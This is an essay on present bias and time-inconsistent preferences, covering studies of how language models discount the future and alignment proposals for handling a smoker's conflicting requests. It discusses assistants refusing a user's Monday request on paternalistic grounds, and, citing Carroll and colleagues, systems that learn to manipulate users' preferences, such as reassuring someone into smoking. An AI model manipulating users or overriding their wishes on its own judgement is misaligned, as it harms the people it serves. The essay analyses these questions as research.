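None of this is present bias. The participants were choosing for other people and had no reward of their own to take now or later. Present bias would also shift choices in a particular direction, towards a reward as it becomes immediate. Stable ratings would not rule out present bias either, because a rater who always judges the doughnut when it is in front of them may approve of it every time.

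### How language models answer questions about waiting

Because people's choices shape language models in several ways, researchers have asked whether the models discount the future as people do. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had models choose between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times as much after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later payment that a model would value the same as $1,000 now. If that payment is $2,000, for example, the discount function at that delay is 0.5. A hyperbola fitted the results for GPT-4o (May 2024) closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Hyperbolas also fitted the results for larger models better than those for smaller ones.

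This resembles human discounting, but every question included an immediate payment, so the answers can't reveal preference reversals. The trend also covers only models whose answers gave a consistent curve, because the researchers left out the rest.

*Utility Engineering* concludes from the hyperbolic shape that larger models put considerable weight on the future. But the weight also depends on the discount parameter k. A payment in 60 months has a weight of 0.63 if k is 0.01 per month, but only 0.016 if k is 1 per month.

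Other studies disagree about how patient the models are. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 took the earlier payment whatever the amounts. *LLM economicus?* (2024), which used sums up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years, found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people. More recent studies mostly find the opposite. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini both had a discount rate (k) of 0.0016 per day, about an eighth of the human figure. Newer models may be more patient, but the questions changed too, so these studies can't establish a trend.

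In *Artificial Finance*, Erdem and Ashok (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, how much money in one year and in ten years would be as good as $100 today. They calculated β and δ from the two amounts, though the models' answers may not be preferences. The table shows the results of applying their formulas to the median answers.

| | One year | Ten years | δ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
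| Seven models | $105 | $259 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| 53 countries and the seven models together | $200 | $1,000 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

The models' β is slightly above 1, which is the reverse of present bias. But the models were probably calculating compound interest, with a different rate for each question, since $100 grows to $105 after one year at 5 per cent and to $259 after ten years at 10 per cent. Erdem and Ashok also report a δ above 1 for several models, which would mean valuing money more the later it comes. Their figures appear to rule this out, because every model's median answer was at most $110 for one year and at least $150 for ten years.

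Many models may have no orderly discount function to measure. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the extra money for waiting, with later payments of roughly $25, $55 and $85. A model with a sensible discount function should choose to wait more often as the extra money increases and less often as the delay increases. Most of the models did not show this pattern, including several that reason before answering.

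Nearly all of these results come from models that newer ones have since replaced. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did include GPT-5.4 in their investment test with a deadline, and it passed, but passing required sound reasoning and no particular degree of patience.

### Text, ratings or the prompt

Models could pick up human-like discounting by imitating text. The models' answers to Erdem and Ashok suggest this, because they used compound interest, as a finance textbook would. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave two Qwen3 models the persona of a heroin user. The estimated k rose from 0.0025 to 0.0041 in the smaller model and from 0.0016 to 0.0025 in the larger one, presumably because their training text describes people with addictions as less patient.

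*Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* estimated a higher discount rate when the question was in a language that clearly marks the future in its grammar (1.95 to 2.21) than in one that doesn't (1.72 to 1.95). *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports that models respond to the wording of choices about waiting much as people do. Psychologists have attributed some of these effects in people to self-control or the brain's reward system, but neither is an obvious explanation for a language model.

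A model that imitates people could discount hyperbolically even if each of those people has time-consistent preferences. Suppose half the people who wrote a model's training text multiply the value of money by 0.99 for each month of waiting, and the other half by 0.8. Their average weight is 0.895 after one month and 0.27 after 60. An exponential discounter with the same one-month weight would give money in 60 months a weight of only 0.001. This effect would explain GPT-4o's curve only if the model averages people's valuations before it chooses. If it imitated one person at a time, the points at which it chose each option half the time would not follow this average.

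Training on human ratings is another possible source of bias. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) compared models before and after developers trained them to follow instructions, in some cases with RLHF. The original models showed little or no bias on most of the tests, while the trained versions showed much more. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) trained different base models on each other's instruction data and came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that models largely keep their original biases. Both findings could be right if a model learns a bias from text but shows it clearly only once it has learned to answer questions. Neither study was mainly about time preference.

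If ratings do affect discounting, they may well make models more patient. A rater comparing two pieces of advice about saving doesn't have to give up any money to approve the prudent one, so a present-biased rater could reward a chatbot for being more patient than the rater is. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same choices between earlier and later payments before and after RLHF, including some in which both payments are in the future.

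Sensitivity to prompts is the best-supported of the three explanations, at least for why the estimates vary so much. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a similar problem with choices about risk. All twelve models they tested were risk-averse and ranked investments fairly consistently. But moving an option within the list could change how much a model valued it, and so could adding a third option that was plainly worse. This mattered mainly when two options were close in value, and researchers use such close choices to estimate discount rates.

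Whatever its source, a model's patience is easy to change. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern to the internal activity of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) used a similar method and found that the effect carried over to financial advice. In its prompts, a user had been offered a choice between one sum now and another after a given number of days. The model's answer depends on what it treats as good advice as well as on any patience of its own, and a user with rent due tomorrow may be right to take the money now.

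## Which of a person's conflicting preferences should count

Someone plans in the evening to exercise before work, but in the morning would rather sleep. Even a complete record of both preferences, including the exact discount function that connects them, doesn't determine which one an adviser or a government should serve. Choosing requires a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observation alone can't supply one. Economists who model present bias usually either favor the evening plan or look for outcomes that the person prefers at every moment.

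### Judging by the plan made in advance

O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, describe a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. On 1 February, virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but when 1 April comes, most people are apt to put the work off. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour the February preference. They imagine an extra period at the start, in which the person has nothing to decide and looks at all later periods from a distance. In the quasi-hyperbolic model, this means setting β to 1 and leaving δ unchanged. This long-run criterion treats present bias as an error.

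A stricter rule, the Pareto criterion, ranks one outcome above another only if none of the person's successive selves objects. O'Donoghue and Rabin's best argument for their view is that this rule gives a single self a veto. In one example, a person with β = 0.8 chooses between seven hours of work on 1 April and eight hours two weeks later. On 1 April the eight hours feel like 6.4, so the person prefers to wait. On every earlier day they prefer the seven hours, and from 2 April onwards they would rather have done them. The Pareto criterion can't rank the two dates because the self on 1 April disagrees with all the others.

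But the two standards often agree. Suppose someone has one cinema ticket, valid in any of four weeks, and the films get better each week, with values of 10, 15, 22 and 33. They have a β of 0.6, don't otherwise discount, and are sophisticated. In week three they would see the film worth 22, because waiting for the 33 is then worth only 19.8. Knowing this, in week two they would see the film worth 15, because waiting for the 22 is worth only 13.2. So they use the ticket in week one on the film worth 10, because waiting for the 15 is worth only 9.

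None of the four selves prefers this to seeing the last film. Even in week one, the last film's 33 is worth 19.8 to the person, but they can't trust themselves to wait for it. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that even a slight present bias can cause severe losses in this way if there are enough steps. Here the long-run criterion overrules the person's choice, but not the preference of any self.

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, acknowledge that economists have not agreed on a criterion, but they expect the long-run criterion to prove the best, partly because it so often matches the Pareto criterion. The main objection is that being far from a choice may distort a person's judgement as much as being close to it. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, note that some people might trust the choice made in the moment, because we properly appreciate a reward only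 then and over-intellectualise it beforehand.

Asking the person to settle the matter doesn't help much. Someone who decides on Friday whether Friday's or Saturday's choice should count is still deciding at a distance from the doughnut. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that such a decision can't show objectively whether distance is an advantage. Proposals that rely on meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences, have the same difficulty.

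### Counting only the choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel try not to take sides between a person's conflicting preferences. They treat the moment of choosing as an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may affect what someone picks but that a planner treats as irrelevant to their welfare. They count one option as better than another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available. They prove that these rankings are never circular and that no other rule that respects every choice can rank more options.

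In one analysis of a sophisticated person with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, one option ranks above another only if its value is higher when its rewards are multiplied by β for each day of delay, while the other option's delayed rewards are multiplied by β only once. Ordinary discounting by δ applies to both. Suppose β is 0.95, δ is almost 1, and the person has had no earlier chance to choose. The table compares a reward of 1 today with a larger one in 30 days.

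| Reward in 30 days | Long-run criterion | Bernheim and Rangel's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | Wait | Take the 1 today |
| 2 | Wait | Undecided |
| 4 | Wait | Undecided |
| 5 | Wait | Wait |

The rule gives no ranking for any later reward between 1.05 and 4.7. The range is so wide because the rule never overrules a choice. In the cinema ticket example, the person chose the 10 when the 33 was available, so the rule can't rank the 33 higher, even though all four selves do. Bernheim and Rangel accept that with daily decisions and noticeable present bias, their rule may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement saving.

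Bernheim and Rangel suggest excluding some choices to get more guidance about a person's welfare. One reason to exclude a choice is that the person misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain are sometimes hit by cars because they look only to the left before crossing, but that doesn't mean they wanted to step into traffic. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that drug-related cues disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward, so choices made near such cues are a poor guide to welfare. It is harder to justify excluding a dieter's choice to eat a doughnut when the dieter fully understands the consequences.

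They also consider excluding choices that people make in stages and counting only those that settle everything at once. If the person has an ordinary budget to spread over a lifetime, the best plan is then the one they prefer at the very first moment. When the first period is short, this is close to the long-run criterion. But the first moment's preference prevails partly because later selves can't choose what happened before them, so no choice reveals what they would have wanted then. I think this lack of evidence about the later selves gives little reason to side with the first.

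### Weighing one self against another

In Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), a man called Fernando can sign an irreversible agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity once he retires. He would like to sign it now, but he expects that when he retires he will want the money to go to his children. Removing present bias doesn't settle which preference should count, because no immediate reward is tempting Fernando and neither preference is a lapse.

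Pettigrew proposes choosing by a weighted average of what a person's past, present and future selves value. A blog post, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, compares the present self to someone who temporarily holds power on behalf of a group. The present self will soon hand over to the next, so it owes some consideration to the selves who will live with its decisions. It may also owe something to the past selves whose sacrifices put it where it is.

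The weights are hard to set. In the gym example, the agent values the session at −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 before buying the membership, but at −1 when the time comes. If the earlier self has a share w of the total weight, exercise wins when 2w > 1 − w, or w > 1/3. But the earlier self's numbers are small partly because the effort and benefit were further away. If the effort counts as 16 for both selves, the earlier value becomes 4 and w only has to be above 1/5, and the agent's choices don't show which scale is right.

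Pettigrew thinks the only principled way to fix the weights of a person's past, present and future selves for a whole life is to make them equal, but rejects this because it would alienate people from their own decisions. A person may share few memories, beliefs or values with the self they will be in fifty years, but equal weights would require them to count that self's wishes as heavily as their present ones. This worry about alienation comes from Peter Railton's discussion of utilitarianism, under which people must give strangers' interests the same weight as their own.

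Giving more weight to the present self can make the person's preferences time-inconsistent again. Suppose the present self always gets 70 per cent of the weight. On the first of the two scales, exercise is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 in advance, but 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 when the time comes, so the person plans to exercise and then doesn't.

Pettigrew accepts that such people can lose money by changing their minds, but denies that this makes them irrational. Someone might pay a little in the morning to get a ticket for *Hamilton* instead of a free one for *In the Heights*, then pay again in the afternoon to switch back. Any change of preference, even an innocent change of taste, creates this risk, and the person may never be offered both trades. This is a reasonable defence of someone like Fernando, whose values change once. It helps the dieter less, because the dieter faces much the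 same pair of choices every week.

### Whether it is irrational to favour the near

In *Rationality and Time Bias*, Podgorski (2025) reviews a long-running philosophical debate about whether people should care at all when their pleasures and pains occur. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates compares pleasures that are near in time to nearby objects, which only look bigger. Henry Sidgwick wrote in the nineteenth century that the "mere difference of priority and posteriority in time" is no reason to care more about one moment's experience than another's. Sidgwick's view is stricter than the long-run criterion because it also rules out steady exponential discounting.

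The usual argument against favouring the near is that timing is arbitrary. Derek Parfit imagined someone who doesn't mind pain on any future Tuesday, and called this pattern of concern arbitrary. If rational preferences need reasons, and being sooner is no more of a reason than being on a Tuesday, then favouring the near is irrational too. Podgorski replies that many philosophers reject the first premise. Followers of David Hume hold that basic desires need no reasons, so long as they don't rest on false beliefs or conflict with each other. Others think a desire can itself supply a reason, because satisfying it makes the person's life go better.

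Parfit also suggested the best-known defence of discounting, that people may reasonably care less about a future self who shares fewer of their memories, beliefs and values. Arif Ahmed objects that these connections don't fade at a constant rate. A person loses many fleeting memories within the next hour, but an hour a year from now will remove very few of the mental states they have today. A discount function that followed the connections would fall steeply at first and then flatten, much like a hyperbola, and would leave the person open to exploitation. Pettigrew agrees that such a person can be exploited but, as with the theatre tickets, denies that this proves they are irrational.

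Podgorski's objection to this defence seems stronger. Suppose Jekyll needs a painful operation that would last one hour, or two hours if he had it on a day when a pill had temporarily removed his memories and changed his personality. If a weak connection to a future self made that self's pain matter less, he might reasonably choose the two hours. Podgorski thinks he should clearly choose the one hour. The defence also doesn't fit everyday present bias, since a dieter loses hardly any memories or values between Saturday and Sunday, and certainly not enough to justify giving the harm of a doughnut half as much weight.

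R. M. Hare distinguished what people prefer now for now from what they prefer now for then. In the original conflict, the evening plan to exercise is a preference now for then, and the morning wish to sleep is a preference now for now. Pettigrew cites Hare's case of a boy who hoped to drive trains when he grew up. Few people would tell the adult to honour that preference after losing all interest in trains. The wish to exercise is different because it usually returns by lunchtime. That seems a better reason to side with the evening plan than the fact that it came first.

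### When the plan is the mistake

Planners can misjudge how they will feel later. In 2003, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin gave the name "projection bias" to one form of this error, in which people expect their future tastes to be more like their present ones than they will be. Suppose a morning run has a benefit of 8, and the effort feels like 10 when the runner is tired but only 2 when they are rested. In the evening they are rested, so they expect the effort to feel like 6, halfway between the two, and plan to run because 8 − 6 = 2. In the morning they are tired and the effort feels like 10, so they stay in bed because 8 − 10 = −2.

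This person doesn't discount at all, and their morning choice to stay in bed is the right one. An observer who assumed present bias would mistake it for a lapse and try to get them up. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that economists are prone to this kind of confusion. For example, someone who keeps buying snacks in small packets, although large ones are cheaper, may be trying to limit how much they eat, or may wrongly predict each time that they won't want much.

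The long-run criterion can handle this case, because O'Donoghue and Rabin define it as what people would wish in advance if fully informed. A fully informed planner would know that the run's disutility is 10 and would cancel it. But then the plans people actually make are not enough to apply the criterion. It also requires finding out how the run will feel, and the person in bed probably knows more about that than the planner did.

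People may also have a good reason to discount hyperbolically. A promised reward can vanish while they wait, perhaps because a shop closes or a friend forgets. Said (2018) explains in *Hyperbolic discounting* that a reward with a 60 per cent chance of surviving the wait is worth 60 per cent of its full value now. If the risk per day is constant and known, this chance falls exponentially with the length of the wait. Peter Sozou pointed out in 1998 that people usually don't know the risk. If it is high, the reward will probably vanish early, so a reward that has lasted a month is probably safe, and the expected risk falls as time passes.

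The person calculates the chance that the reward survives by averaging over the possible risks. If these follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance that the reward survives until time t is 1/(1 + kt), which is the hyperbola. With an average risk of 1 per cent a day, a reward a year away keeps about 22 per cent of its value. If the person knew the risk was exactly 1 per cent a day, the reward would keep only about 2.6 per cent. A person can therefore discount noticeably over a day and moderately over a year without being biased.

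This does not justify changing one's mind as the rewards get closer. In the earlier choice between 10 and a 15 that comes a day later, with k = 1, someone who discounts only for risk will take the 10 if it is available today, but plan to wait for the 15 if the 10 is ten days away. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* notes that if ten days pass and both rewards are still on offer, the person should have lowered their estimate of the risk. The chance that the 15 lasts one more day is now 11/12, so it is worth 13.75, and they should still wait.

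Uncertain risk can explain why people answer the two questions differently in a single session, the format most experiments use. It doesn't explain why someone would abandon the plan on the tenth day, unless they had learned something new about the risk. The argument therefore weakens some of the evidence for present bias, but it doesn't justify the dieter's decision to give in on Saturday.

In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) more directly challenge the idea that inconsistency is an error. They argue that a forward-looking person should care about their overall well-being in every future period, which includes how each later self feels about its own future. They show that anyone who does this must be time-inconsistent.

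Suppose someone gives their overall well-being tomorrow a weight of 0.4, and multiplies that weight by 0.4 for each further day. A pleasure tomorrow has a weight of 0.4. A pleasure in two days has a direct weight of 0.16, but it also adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 through tomorrow's well-being, because tomorrow's self will be looking forward to it. Its total weight is 0.32. A pleasure in three days has a total weight of 0.256, and each later weight is 0.8 times the one before.

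These are exactly the weights of a present-biased person with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8. Setting β to 1 would correct someone who gives too much weight to today, but it would misrepresent someone who cares about each later self's whole outlook, even though both would make the same choices. But the long-run criterion is meant to help people who regret their lapses and call them mistakes, and they fit the first description better.

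### Paternalism

If present bias is an error, governments have a reason to correct it, though critics regard such intervention as paternalism. Rasmusen (2012) describes a common argument for taxing or banning vices, which is that they make a person happy now but cause greater unhappiness later. Economists call this later harm an internality, by analogy with externalities, which fall on other people. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi used a model with hyperbolic discounting to show how cigarette taxes could make smokers themselves better off.

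The doughnut example shows both the appeal of such a tax and its risk. A buyer who weighs the pleasure of 4 against only half of the next day's harm of 7 values the doughnut at 0.5 and buys it. A tax worth 3.5 to the buyer makes up for the uncounted half of the harm, which stops the purchase and leaves the buyer 3 better off by the long-run criterion. Another buyer, who would suffer harm of only 3.5 and counts all of it, also values the doughnut at 0.5. The tax stops this purchase too, and the buyer loses that 0.5 for no good reason.

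The two buyers behave alike without the tax, so a government would have to know how common each kind is. O'Donoghue and Rabin, who favour the long-run criterion, think differences in how much people smoke are far more likely to come from taste, prices or peer pressure in youth than from differences in present bias. Heavy consumption is therefore poor evidence that someone needs protection from themselves.

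The economist Robert Sugden makes a deeper criticism, arguing that most attempts to correct people's choices assume each person has an inner rational agent with latent preferences that psychology keeps it from acting on. If there is no such agent, officials who claim to act on its behalf are imposing their own view. Thoma (2020) finds this critique powerful but argues that Bernheim and Rangel's approach can withstand it if economists rethink why they respect choices. Bernheim and Rangel rely on actual choices and don't need to say what lies behind them. But unless they exclude some choices, their rule doesn't settle whether someone should wait 30 days for four times as much.

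*Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Sunstein, 2020) proposes that regulators should by default respect people's choices about their own lives, but only if those choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free from behavioural biases. The first condition is fairly easy to apply, but the second is harder here because people who disagree about present bias also disagree about whether the morning choice is biased. Bernheim and Rangel would substitute other people's choices only in extreme cases, such as dementia, where nearly all of a person's own decisions are suspect, and they suggest using the choices of similar people whose decision-making works normally.

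Defenders of the long-run view can also reply that they are enforcing the person's own plan, and that the person can ask for this. Someone could volunteer to pay a forfeit for missing the gym, and nobody else would have to. This answers much of the charge, but a purely voluntary scheme would miss naive people, who expect to keep their plans anyway and see no reason to sign up. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when a task's costs are immediate, a small present bias can severely harm only naive people, who put the task off again and again.

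## Corrections proposed by alignment researchers

A daily smoker who wants to quit has an AI assistant that does their shopping. On Sunday evening they tell it not to buy cigarettes, and on Monday morning they ask it for a packet. Suppose a cigarette brings relief worth 3 at once and harm worth 5 later, and the smoker gives everything later half weight (β = 0.5) but otherwise doesn't discount. On Monday the cigarette is worth 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 to them, so they want it. On Sunday the relief and the harm are both in the future, so the cigarette is worth 1.5 − 2.5 = −1 and they don't want it.

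A learner with an explicit model of present bias might work out why the two requests differ, and IRD or ratings collected after the outcome might correct other errors. But none of these methods determines whether the system should buy the packet. Most proposals that address that question are arguments, some with formal definitions and small worked examples. Researchers have run experiments only on methods that help people carry out a plan, and one of those experiments used simulated people.

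### What the smoker would want on reflection

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, this is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, to the extent that their wishes then agreed. Yudkowsky meant this for humanity as a whole, but an assistant that applied the idea to a single smoker would predict what an improved version of the smoker would want, and would probably refuse to buy cigarettes.

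The idealised smoker refuses mainly because they are more the person they wish to be, not because they know more. At half weight, the harm would have to be above 6 to outweigh the relief, so a smoker who learned that it was 5 and not 4 would still smoke on Monday. Idealising the smoker in this way already assumes that the wish to quit should win.

Paul Christiano suggested in 2012 that an AI's goal could be whatever a person would write down after deliberating for a very long time in a simulated environment. Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* treats such proposals as attempts to define good behaviour, even if nobody could carry them out. Ambitious value learning, another such attempt, would use human behaviour to learn a utility function good enough for an AI to improve on people's own choices. It would have unlimited computing power and data, like Christiano's learner with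 the complete lookup table.

Present bias could also affect the simulated person's deliberation, because thinking takes effort now and its benefits come later. If another day of thought takes 1 unit of effort and improves the final answer by 1.5 units, a deliberator with a β of 0.5 values that day at −0.25 and stops. The designers could set the length of the deliberation in advance, but they would also have to decide whether the simulated environment contains temptations such as cigarettes.

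In the comments on Shah's post, Wei Dai suggests that the AI learn in two stages. It would first learn how people want to live while they work out their values, perhaps in a safe place with time to think and talk. It would then learn their values only from lives like that. Shah replies that this assumes people may be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go. Dai accepts that he is almost certainly wrong about that too.

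The smoker might answer the first-stage question differently on Sunday and Monday. Years of reflection might lead to the same goals from either answer, but Shah thinks it is broadly correct that people's considered goals can depend on which arguments they happen to hear.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) regard better-informed preferences as a partial solution. These help when someone is wrong about the facts or hasn't thought enough, but not when an addictive environment has changed what the person wants, because the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones.

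### Preferences about preferences

A system could instead try to determine which of their own motives the smoker rejects. Stuart Armstrong's *Learning (meta-)preferences* lists procrastination and addiction among the problems that are hard to capture with a model of true preferences plus random noise. An addict may want to stay addicted, even though they would have wanted never to start if they had not become addicted.

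Armstrong proposes correcting a person's revealed preferences with a bias term that depends entirely on their meta-preferences, so something counts as a bias only if the person regards it as one at some level. The smoker's choices on Monday imply a value of 0.5 for the cigarette. If the smoker rejects the extra weight they give to immediate relief, the bias term is −2.5, the corrected value is −2, and the assistant doesn't buy the packet. If another person smokes just as much but is happy to live for the moment, the assistant makes no correction and buys the packet.

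Meta-preferences can conflict. The smoker may want more self-control but also dislike being someone who plans every pleasure. Armstrong provisionally lets higher-order preferences override lower ones. For example, a third-order preference for imagination could override part of a second-order preference for avoiding procrastination. This rule doesn't help when the conflicting preferences are of the same order, as the smoker's seem to be.

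Armstrong's 2019 research agenda combines a person's preferences by weighting them. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI infers most of the preferences, while people supply the assumptions and the method for combining them. The weights start from a default method, and meta-preferences can then change them.

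When meta-preferences of equal strength pull in opposite directions, the result depends on the designers' default weights. Suppose the default counts Sunday's −1 and Monday's 0.5 equally. The total is −0.5, so the assistant doesn't buy cigarettes. If the wish for self-control doubles the weight of Sunday's preference and the wish for spontaneity doubles the weight of Monday's, the total is −1 and the assistant still doesn't buy. But if the default gives Monday three times the weight of Sunday, because the smoker asks for cigarettes so often, the total is +0.5 before the adjustments and +1 after them, so the assistant buys in both cases.

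Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the method to a simple invented agent with contradictory preferences. The example makes the steps easier to follow but doesn't test the method on people.

Present bias could return because meta-preferences may also change from day to day. The 2019 agenda aims to represent what a person wants at one time or over a short interval, and on Monday morning the smoker may not mind being a smoker. The earlier post suggests using the person's behaviour over the past year, which would cover both moods and which the AI can no longer influence. But the AI would still have to work out which meta-preferences the person would have endorsed if asked, and Armstrong warns that it could influence the answer by choosing which questions to ask.

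In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that all such corrections need normative judgements from outside the person's preferences. For example, someone has to decide what counts as full information or which circumstances make a choice unreliable. Armstrong's method leaves more of these judgements to the smoker than most methods do, but the designers still decide that rejecting a craving counts for more than having one.

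### Narrow tasks and the latest instruction

Designers could avoid the question by building systems that learn only what people want from a particular task. Christiano calls this narrow value learning, as opposed to ambitious value learning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a learned reward can be adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value off against another. If a system built for a narrow task learns the wrong reward, it can also do only limited damage.

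A narrow shopping assistant would learn the smoker's usual brand, the cheapest shop and how long a packet lasts. It would leave the decision to quit to the smoker, but it could still make quitting harder. Suppose the walk to the shop is worth −1 to the smoker, and on Monday the cigarette is worth only 0.5. Without the assistant, the smoker stays at home and doesn't smoke. If the assistant correctly learns that the smoker dislikes the walk and arranges free delivery, the smoker has the cigarette and is 2 worse off by the long-run criterion.

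Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which start out uncertain about those preferences and learn about them from human behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to ask before it acts. It also has a reason to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so is evidence that it is doing something wrong.

The assistant can learn whether the smoker is present-biased, but only by asking about a cigarette before the day it is offered. Suppose it thinks the smoker is equally likely to be present-biased, with a cigarette really worth −2, or consistent, with a cigarette worth 0.5. On Monday both kinds of smoker value that day's cigarette at 0.5, so asking then can't distinguish them. On Sunday the present-biased smoker values Monday's cigarette at −1, while the consistent one still values it at 0.5. Under noisy rationality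 with α = 1, the present-biased smoker refuses it 73 per cent of the time and the consistent one 38 per cent. After refusals on five Sundays, the assistant can be about 96 per cent sure that the smoker is present-biased, provided it has ruled out other explanations, such as that the smoker enjoys making resolutions.

Suppose a smoker tells a machine on Sunday not to buy cigarettes, then asks it for one on Monday. If the machine estimates that buying the cigarette is worth about −1.9 and defers only because people usually know best, it would refuse. If its designers make it obey the latest instruction, Monday's request always overrides Sunday's. If they make it obey the earliest, a smoker who has genuinely reconsidered can never cancel the ban.

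One compromise is to make any request to lift the ban take effect a day later. On Monday the smoker would be deciding about Tuesday's cigarette, which is worth −1 to them, so they wouldn't ask. Someone who had really changed their mind would only have to wait a day. With hyperbolic discounting, the delay might have to be longer if the harm is far off. The smoker could still walk to the shop and buy cigarettes in the meantime.

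### When the system can change the preference

Russell also warns that a system trained to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food and then asks it for fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would then be content with an outcome that might have horrified her at the start.

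Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has states s, actions a, probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. A DR-MDP adds a variable θ for everything about the person that affects their judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions affect the next θ as well as the next state:

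T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

Some alignment researchers call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every set of preferences θ that can occur. The designers must then choose which θ to use to evaluate each action.

Suppose the smoker's assistant can either support quitting or reassure the smoker that smoking is fine. After a day of support the smoker wants to quit, and after a day of reassurance they are content to smoke. They judge each day's help as follows:

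| Smoker's state | Support | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to quit | 1 | −4 |
| Content to smoke | −1 | 3 |

The totals over 30 days depend on which state does the judging:

| Which judgement counts | Support every day | Reassure every day |
|---|---|---|
| Each day's own, starting from wanting to quit | 30 | 83 |
| The first day's, if the smoker wants to quit | 30 | −120 |
| The first day's, if the smoker is content | −30 | 90 |
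| The last day's | 30 | 90 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to using each day's judgement, because they add up clicks, each of which reflects the person's state of mind at the time. Such a system would make the first day worse if that left the smoker content later. Learning a reward model once and then optimising it comes closer to using the first day's judgement. That removes the incentive to talk the smoker out of quitting, but it can lock in whatever the smoker wanted when the developers collected the data.

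A shorter planning horizon would help in this example, because over three days support scores 3 and reassurance only 2. But a system that plans three days ahead ignores nearly all the harm from smoking. Carroll and colleagues also find that short horizons can create other incentives to influence people.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight rules for choosing which of a person's changing preferences should count, and finds that each either encourages unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be very useful. One of the cautious rules allows only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. Suppose a system could support a smoker in quitting or reassure them about smoking. Support fails the test because the smoker dislikes it when content to smoke, reassurance fails because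 they dislike it when they want to quit, and no mixture of the two passes. Doing nothing always passes, but the person keeps smoking.

The scores alone can't show which rule is right. The same scores could describe someone who worries needlessly about eating harmless foods, in which case reassurance would be good treatment. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own examples, where changing the story can make the same influence seem desirable.

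Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this model. They accept that AI systems will influence what people want and propose five constraints on how:

- **Inner coherence** limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. The smoker could become more coherent by quitting, but also by ceasing to care about quitting.
- **Reflective endorsement** requires that the person doesn't reject the outcome when they look back at the end. A smoker whom the assistant has made content would pass.
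- **Bounded influence** limits how far and how fast preferences move away from where they would have gone under some baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity** forbids making factual errors worse. This would stop the assistant from claiming that cigarettes are safe, though not from saying that life is short.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty** favours keeping the person's options open when the system is unsure what they want.

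If the baseline is no intervention, helping the smoker quit counts as influence, but leaving them addicted doesn't. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that this baseline is inadequate for addiction, where intervening may be necessary to preserve the person's agency. They leave open which baseline to use, what the limits should be, and how to measure them, and they report no experiments.

### Duties and roles

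Trustees and lawyers also have clients who give unwise instructions. They are fiduciaries, whom the law requires to act with loyalty and care towards the people relying on them. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) proposes procedures for designing AI systems that meet these duties. One legal interpretation of loyalty is obeying the person's directions, and another is serving their best interests with some discretion. Benthall and Shekman favour the second for AI, because no set of instructions can cover everything a complex system does.

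An obedient fiduciary would buy the smoker the packet of cigarettes on Monday. One that served the smoker's best interests might refuse, but it would have to know what those interests are. Benthall and Shekman suggest combining several kinds of evidence, such as choices, stated preferences and measures of well-being. They point out that people may want a fiduciary precisely when they can't act in their own best interests, which makes their choices a poor guide to those interests.

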